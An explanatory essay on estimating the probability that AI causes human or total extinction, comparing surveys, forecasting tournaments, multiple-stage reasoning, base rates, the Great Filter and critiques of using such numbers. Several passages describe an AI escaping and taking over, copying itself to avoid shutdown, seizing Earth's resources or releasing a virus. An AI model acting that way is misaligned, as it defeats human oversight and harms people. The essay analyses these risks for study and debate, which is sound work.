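| An AI that then moves most of its industry into space | 10% | 1% |
| An AI that may or may not keep expanding on Earth, with even odds | 50% | 5% |
| An AI that takes all the Earth's resources | 99% | 9.9% |

The same 10 per cent risk to humans gives anything from one in a million to almost one in ten for all life.

Each row treats one cause of extinction as if it were the only one. A more realistic estimate would combine several. Suppose that if AI kills everyone, there is a 30 per cent chance that it does so with a human-only pathogen, a 20 per cent chance that it uses industrial gases, and a 50 per cent chance that it takes all the Earth's resources. Then the probability for all life is:

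10% × (0.3 × 0.00001 + 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 5%

Nearly all of the total comes from the scenario in which an AI takes the Earth's resources. If such an AI had only a 20 per cent chance of reaching the last microbes, the total would fall to about 1 per cent. The figures for pathogens and gases hardly affect the total, so improving the estimate depends mainly on working out how far a machine industry would expand.

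For animals and plants the same method gives a higher number. If the resource-hungry AI had a 90 per cent chance of destroying all complex life, and the gases a 50 per cent chance, the result would be:

10% × (0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 5.5%

Hubinger's figure is for the next ten years, but even an AI that was certain to sterilise the planet eventually would almost certainly not have killed the deepest microbes by 2036. The figures above for all life therefore have to be read as the probability that AI kills every human within the decade and that everything else dies later.

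An estimate that started from the AI Impacts median would need one more factor, because that 10 per cent covers human disempowerment as well as extinction. If extinction accounted for half of that, and all other life then had a 20 per cent chance of ending, the result would be 10% × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1 per cent. No survey has measured either the 0.5 or the 0.2.

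## Why do the estimates differ, and how far can they be trusted?

Some estimates differ because they cover different outcomes or periods, but people also disagree enormously when they answer the same question. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) describes the Institute's 2023 study of 22 people who disagreed sharply, 11 of them worried about AI and 11 sceptical.

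### What the worried and the sceptical disagreed about

Neither the sceptics nor the worried participants were chosen at random. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. The worried participants were all experts suggested by Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by people in the effective altruism movement.

Over eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Many of those who changed their estimates said the arguments in the project were not the reason.

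Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Their expectations for the next few years don't explain much of it either. The Institute looked for "cruxes", questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical worried participant and a typical sceptic by only about 1.2 points.

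The sceptics mostly found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views. The break-in at Hugging Face happened three years later, so their estimates don't reflect it.

The groups agreed on some points despite their different headline estimates. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40 per cent chance, and the sceptics 30 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. So the sceptics also saw a substantial risk of serious harm, but much later and not necessarily through extinction.

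The sceptics and the worried group also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how well society would respond, and whether killing every human would remain difficult for an advanced AI. RAND's work is directly relevant to the last question. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

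Among the questions that could change their estimates, one of the most informative for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Trusting well-informed colleagues may be reasonable, but it makes eleven similar estimates from one community weaker evidence than eleven independent ones.

### "And" steps and "or" routes

A reader of the study pointed out that the worried group began its summary of its own position with the claim that survival requires many things to go right, and that the sceptics left this claim out when they summarised that position. Whether someone assumes that many things must happen for survival or for disaster can change their estimate more than any single piece of evidence.

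Multiplying the probabilities of several steps makes a disaster look unlikely. Six steps at 50 per cent each give 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 per cent, while six steps at 80 per cent each give about 26 per cent.

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver used this method on Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican presidential nomination. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online reference work on reasoning and AI, reports that Silver listed six stages, gave Trump at most a 50 per cent chance of passing each, and put his chance of winning the nomination at about 2 per cent. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's method would have given him a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75 per cent.

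Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy and recommends never using the method. He has three complaints:

- People forget how much passing the early stages should change their view of the later ones.
- People overlook other routes to the same outcome.
- People prefer middling probabilities, so anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by listing enough stages.

The early stages can have a large effect. Suppose half the students in a class have prepared and pass any exam 90 per cent of the time, while the others pass 10 per cent of the time. A randomly chosen student has a 50 per cent chance of passing any one exam. Multiplying three of these 50 per cent chances gives a 12.5 per cent chance of passing three exams, but the true figure is about 36 per cent, because a student who passes the first two has almost certainly prepared.

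In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), the blogger Jeff Kaufman defends the method of multiplying the probabilities of successive steps against Yudkowsky, who had used one of Kaufman's calculations as a bad example. Kaufman had estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had gone well, as the method requires. He accepts that people find it hard to imagine this fully, but says that businesses routinely use such chains to predict how many visitors to a website will become customers, and that this works better than guessing the total directly. Businesses can measure each step, though, which nobody can do for the end of humanity. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (van Gelder, 2016) discusses the claim that people often make the opposite error, failing to multiply at all and so overestimating the probability of long chains of events.

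In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith warns that adding premises will generally lower the result, because people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, but that using very few can hide how many things have to happen. For example, somebody might give 40 per cent to "AI escapes and takes over", but 50 per cent to the escape and 50 per cent to a takeover after it, which multiply to 25 per cent. At least one of these answers must be wrong, but we can't tell which from the arithmetic. Carlsmith also calls his estimate a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without all of his premises being true.

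Listing alternative routes has the opposite effect. If any one of five independent routes would lead to disaster and each has a 10 per cent chance, the total is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

If the true chance of each route is only 2 per cent, the total is under 10 per cent. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* makes this point and adds that people seldom do the sum. Instead they say there are many ways for something to happen, which hides the overestimate. The routes may also share a cause. If a single advance in alignment would close all five, treating them as independent overstates the danger.

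In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) puts the chance that AI leads to ruin within our lifetimes at more than 90 per cent. He argues that ruin would follow if people don't solve the technical problem of alignment, if the organisations involved don't behave well, or if nobody has a plan for using the technology to prevent others from destroying the world.

*AI Survival Stories* instead sets up the problem so that humanity needs only one of four routes to work. The moderate optimist gives each route a 50 per cent chance of working, which puts the chance of destruction at 6.25 per cent. If humanity needed all four to work, the same figures would put it at 93.75 per cent.

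The choice between these structures should depend on facts about the world. If a worldwide ban held, nobody would need to align a superintelligence, so a ban and alignment are alternatives. If companies go ahead, a good alignment method would help only if they used it, so the method and its use are both necessary. A realistic estimate needs both "and" and "or", and an estimate that uses only one has probably left something out.

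### The search for a base rate

Forecasters often start from how frequently similar things have happened and then adjust for the details. They call this frequency a base rate, and the set of similar cases a reference class. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes for an AI that outperforms humans. These are three of the comparisons, as estimates of the risk over 50 years:

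| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that died out because a more capable one arrived | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |
| Extinction from an invention that people feared | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Extinction from other alleged threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0% | 0.056% | 0.005% |

The comparison with other species worries people most, but its average depends on the method used. An ordinary weighted average gives 6.7 per cent, while a geometric mean, which reduces the effect of the highest values, gives about 0.5 per cent. The comparison also assumes that AI systems resemble a species, which Hendrycks's critics dispute. Even humans, the most destructive species in this class, have left most other life alive, so the record contains no example of a newcomer ending all life.

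Feared inventions seem more reassuring, since none has wiped out humanity. But a record of no disasters doesn't mean a risk of zero. Freitas-Groff used a statistical rule that starts from an open-minded assumption and lowers the estimate with each harmless case:

estimated risk = 0.5 ÷ (number of harmless inventions + 1)

After 81 harmless inventions, this gives 0.61 per cent, the lowest figure in the table. Another common starting assumption would give 1.2 per cent from the same 81 cases, so the result depends heavily on the starting assumption. The record is also biased, as is the long history of life on Earth, because only survivors can compile it.

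Deaths from AI so far are no better a guide to the risk. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal argues that there have been too few to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe current AI rather than the future AI people are worried about.

Freitas-Groff combines reference classes in different ways and gets estimates of the chance of AI-caused human extinction by 2070 that range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The expected share of human resources that AI would come to control is much higher, at between 5 and 60 per cent. Critics call this method "reference-class tennis", because each side can choose the comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are still more plausible than others, and that people can at least see which ones a high or low estimate depends on. That is a fair defence, but with a range this wide, the answer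 still depends mostly on judgement about which comparisons to use.

### The silence of the sky

Other planets might supply the missing cases. Astronomers have searched for signs of technology elsewhere for about 60 years and found none. One explanation is a "great filter", an obstacle that stops almost all life from developing far enough for others to detect it.

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), the astronomer Michael Garrett proposes that AI is the filter. He argues that any civilisation would probably develop superintelligence before it could settle other planets, because software improves faster than spaceflight. Everyone would still be on one planet when the danger arrived. Rival groups might give AI control of weapons and start a nuclear war, or a superintelligence might regard its makers as a nuisance and release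 a virus. He therefore estimates that civilisations that broadcast by radio last only 100 to 200 years.

He puts this lifetime, L, into the Drake equation, which estimates the number N of such civilisations in the galaxy at any time. The other factors cover how often suitable planets form and how often life, intelligence and technology arise on them. On optimistic assumptions, he puts the planetary factors at 0.1 and the biological ones at another 0.1:

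N = 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 × L

If civilisations lasted between 100 and 200 years (L), the galaxy would have only one or two, and astronomers could easily miss them. If they lasted a million years, it would have 10,000.

The silence fits other explanations as well as it fits Garrett's. He notes that biologists often suggest far lower values for the biological factors. If those came to one in a billion instead of one in ten, there would almost certainly be nobody for us to hear, even if every civilisation lasted a million years. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) suggests that the ordinary odds of survival in a dangerous universe may be enough to explain the silence without any single filter. If life faced ten separate hazards and had an even chance of surviving each, it would survive all ten in fewer than one case in 1,000.

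Using AI in particular as the filter raises another problem, because an AI that killed its makers would still exist and might be easier to detect than they had been. Garrett himself writes that a civilisation of machines would be especially well suited to space and could spread through the galaxy. AI can explain the silence only if it usually stays quiet or dies along with its makers, as it might in a nuclear war. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts that AI is dangerous but argues that a civilisation with AI and automated industry would have good reasons to send out at least some quiet probes, for example to preserve knowledge or observe rare life.

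This objection matters a great deal for the end of all life, because the argument from resources predicts machines that keep expanding. If they enclosed their stars, they would give off heat that astronomers could look for. If civilisations were common and usually ended this way, the sky should not look empty. So either few civilisations build such machines, or the machines usually stop expanding early. We can't tell which from the empty sky, and we can't use it to raise or lower our estimate of the risk on Earth by any particular amount.

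### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology) that governments should ignore estimates of the probability of existential risk from AI. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past cases, a reliable theory or personal judgement.

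Narayanan and Kapoor think past cases are too different from AI to base an estimate on, and that nobody has a theory of technology and politics good enough to calculate from. For asteroids, by contrast, astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones, and can use physics to estimate how much dust would darken the sky. For AI, they argue, forecasters have only their judgement, and even people who have studied the subject disagree widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent, a 48-fold range. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' explanations, they found ordinary speculation, such as the idea that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

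They suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They admit that there may be reasons for underestimates too but leave these aside, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict other people's freedom. That argument concerns what governments may justly do and doesn't make a low estimate more accurate than a high one.

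Similar doubts led Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND to study only whether AI could kill everyone. Other people can check a claim about warheads or tonnes of gas, and a list of the abilities an AI would need gives governments something to watch for. But to decide how much to spend on AI compared with other dangers, somebody still has to judge how likely an AI is to acquire those abilities and use them.

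### Can anyone do without a number?

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough probabilities are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is one of the options. It compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after engineers warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials either, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch.

People who refuse to give a number may also be using one without saying so. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor speak of policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and that readers will interpret "negligible" very differently. The essay gives the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Newspapers disagreed about whether it would happen, while the site's combined forecast rose from 34 per cent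 in mid-December to 70 per cent on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. This is good evidence that such forecasts can summarise confusing news, but forecasters had many earlier wars to learn from, and there is no such record for AI ending biological life.

Writing numbers down also exposes mistakes, including one in that essay. It imagines a person who gives AI a one-in-a-million chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The person thinks a major AI cyberattack is 1 per cent likely, and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. But the cyberattack route alone already has a probability of:

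1% × 0.1% = 0.001%

That is one in 100,000, ten times the person's estimate for all routes together. Nobody could have spotted this inconsistency if the person had only said "very unlikely".

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor raised a different problem, which is that the probability depends on what people do about the risk. If astronomers were certain to find and deflect every dangerous asteroid, the risk would be close to zero, but they would still have to keep looking. An estimate for AI is therefore of limited use without a stated assumption about how much safety work people will do. Williams's 70 per cent is more useful than most in this respect because it assumed no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

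### What a track record can show

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's success with ordinary events is no evidence of skill with very rare ones. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet on their assumptions, the other forecaster's greater accuracy would show reliably only after about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

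These numbers are so large partly because the two people forecast different events, so luck affects their scores separately. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under either rule, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1 per cent. A simpler test would ask for forecasts of many independent rare events. If somebody gave 300 of them a 1 per cent chance each and none happened, that person would probably be overestimating, because the chance of that result would be only about 5 per cent if the forecasts were right (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Organisers could therefore test how people handle small probabilities in general, but not whether this skill carries over to human extinction.

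The best available record of the forecasters' accuracy comes from the 2022 tournament, in which 38 questions had resolved by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters underestimated it more than experts did, and that language models scored significantly higher than participants had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

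This counts against the sceptics' assumption that change will be slow, at least for AI. It doesn't show that their extinction estimates were too low by any particular amount, because they could have underestimated how fast AI improves and still be right that it won't kill everyone. The experts and superforecasters were equally accurate overall, which also gives no reason to prefer the experts' 3 per cent to the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent.

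### Ranges and ignorance

A very low estimate depends on the argument behind it being right. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) explains that when a report puts a risk at one in a billion, this is only the risk if its reasoning is sound. The full probability is:

P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(unsound) × P(disaster if unsound)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's reasoning is unsound, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The total chance of disaster is then about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The same problem affects LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01 per cent and Yampolskiy's of 99.9 per cent. Even a small chance of a flaw in Yampolskiy's reasoning would raise the chance of survival well above one in 1,000.

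In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) recommends separating ignorance from chance. He imagines a six-sided die on which someone has seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, so the "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. The three unseen faces could also have stars, so the "Plausibility" is 4/6. Someone who had to name a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three seen faces has a star.

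He applies this to the 2023 study, using the groups' starting figures of 25 and 0.1 per cent. He turns evidence for and against a catastrophe into a probability like this:

probability = evidence for ÷ (evidence for + evidence against)

Both groups could have had the same amount of evidence for a catastrophe, 0.0005. If the sceptics had 0.4995 of evidence against it and the worried group only 0.0015, the formula gives a probability of 0.1 per cent for the sceptics and 25 per cent for the worried group. They would then disagree about how strong the reassuring evidence is and how much is unknown. Nobody asked the participants whether they reasoned this way, so this is only one possible reading.

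Lohn's method shows how much experts don't know, but it still requires judgement. In one of his examples, one expert is 15 per cent certain of a catastrophe and another is 20 per cent certain. If the remaining 85 and 80 per cent represent ignorance, their combined Belief in a catastrophe is 32 per cent. If they represent confidence that there will be no catastrophe, one standard rule gives about 4 per cent.

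A simpler option is to give each step a range. Bates does this in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* and arrives at a best estimate of about 1.6 per cent for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. Bates also argues that averages mislead. Suppose a disaster needs two steps, and each is equally likely to have a true probability of 10 or 90 per cent. The four possible products are 1, 9, 9 and 81 per cent. Their average is 25 per cent, although three of the four are below 10 per cent. For a single decision that can't wait, the average is still the right number to use, because it includes the bad case. The range is useful if further research could reveal which case is true.

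### From probabilities to decisions

The usual way to use a probability in a decision is to multiply it by what is at stake, which gives an expected value. Gowers does this when he explains why he joined the advisory panel of an institute that Tsimerman is setting up for mathematicians to work on AI safety. If they could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million:

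0.001 × 8.2 billion = 8.2 million

This is an average over possible outcomes, and in 999 cases out of 1,000 the work would make no difference to whether humanity survived. The figure is for a fall in risk of 0.1 percentage points, such as from 10 to 9.9 per cent. Cutting a 10 per cent risk by a thousandth, to 9.99 per cent, would save only 820,000 lives on average. The work might also do harm, for instance by making dangerous systems look safe enough to release. If it had a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 points and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected saving would fall to about 1.6 million lives.

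Narayanan and Kapoor object that enormous stakes can make almost any probability seem decisive. Some people count everyone who might ever live among the losses from extinction. If that were 10²⁴ people, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction would mean a trillion lives lost on average, more than a hundred times the number of people alive. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. In a similar case, "Pascal's mugging", a stranger with no weapon gets someone's wallet by threatening a sufficiently vast harm. Counting the rest of the living world would raise the stakes further without making extinction any more likely.

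*Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people give for AI disaster are far from tiny. This answers the Pascal's mugging objection but not the complaint that the probabilities lack a foundation. A large probability can still be a guess, whereas the small risk of dying on a commercial flight is backed by good evidence. Gowers's calculation doesn't depend on future generations or infinite rewards, but it still needs a reason to believe the 0.1 per cent figure.

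The benefit of reducing the risk varies widely across Freitas-Groff's range. A programme that removed a hundredth of the extinction risk would save about 14 million lives on average if the risk were 1 in 6, but only about 8,200 if it were 1 in 10,000. Saving 8,200 lives might still justify an inexpensive research programme, but it would be a poor reason to stop AI development altogether, and stopping would also give up any lives AI might save.

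Vermeer rejects a complete halt because people care a great deal about AI's benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He recommends measures that would be worthwhile even if AI never threatened anyone, such as reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and watching for new diseases. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but they claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. In a comment on AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably. He also asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. Disease monitoring alone, for example, would do little against an AI that was taking over the planet's industry.
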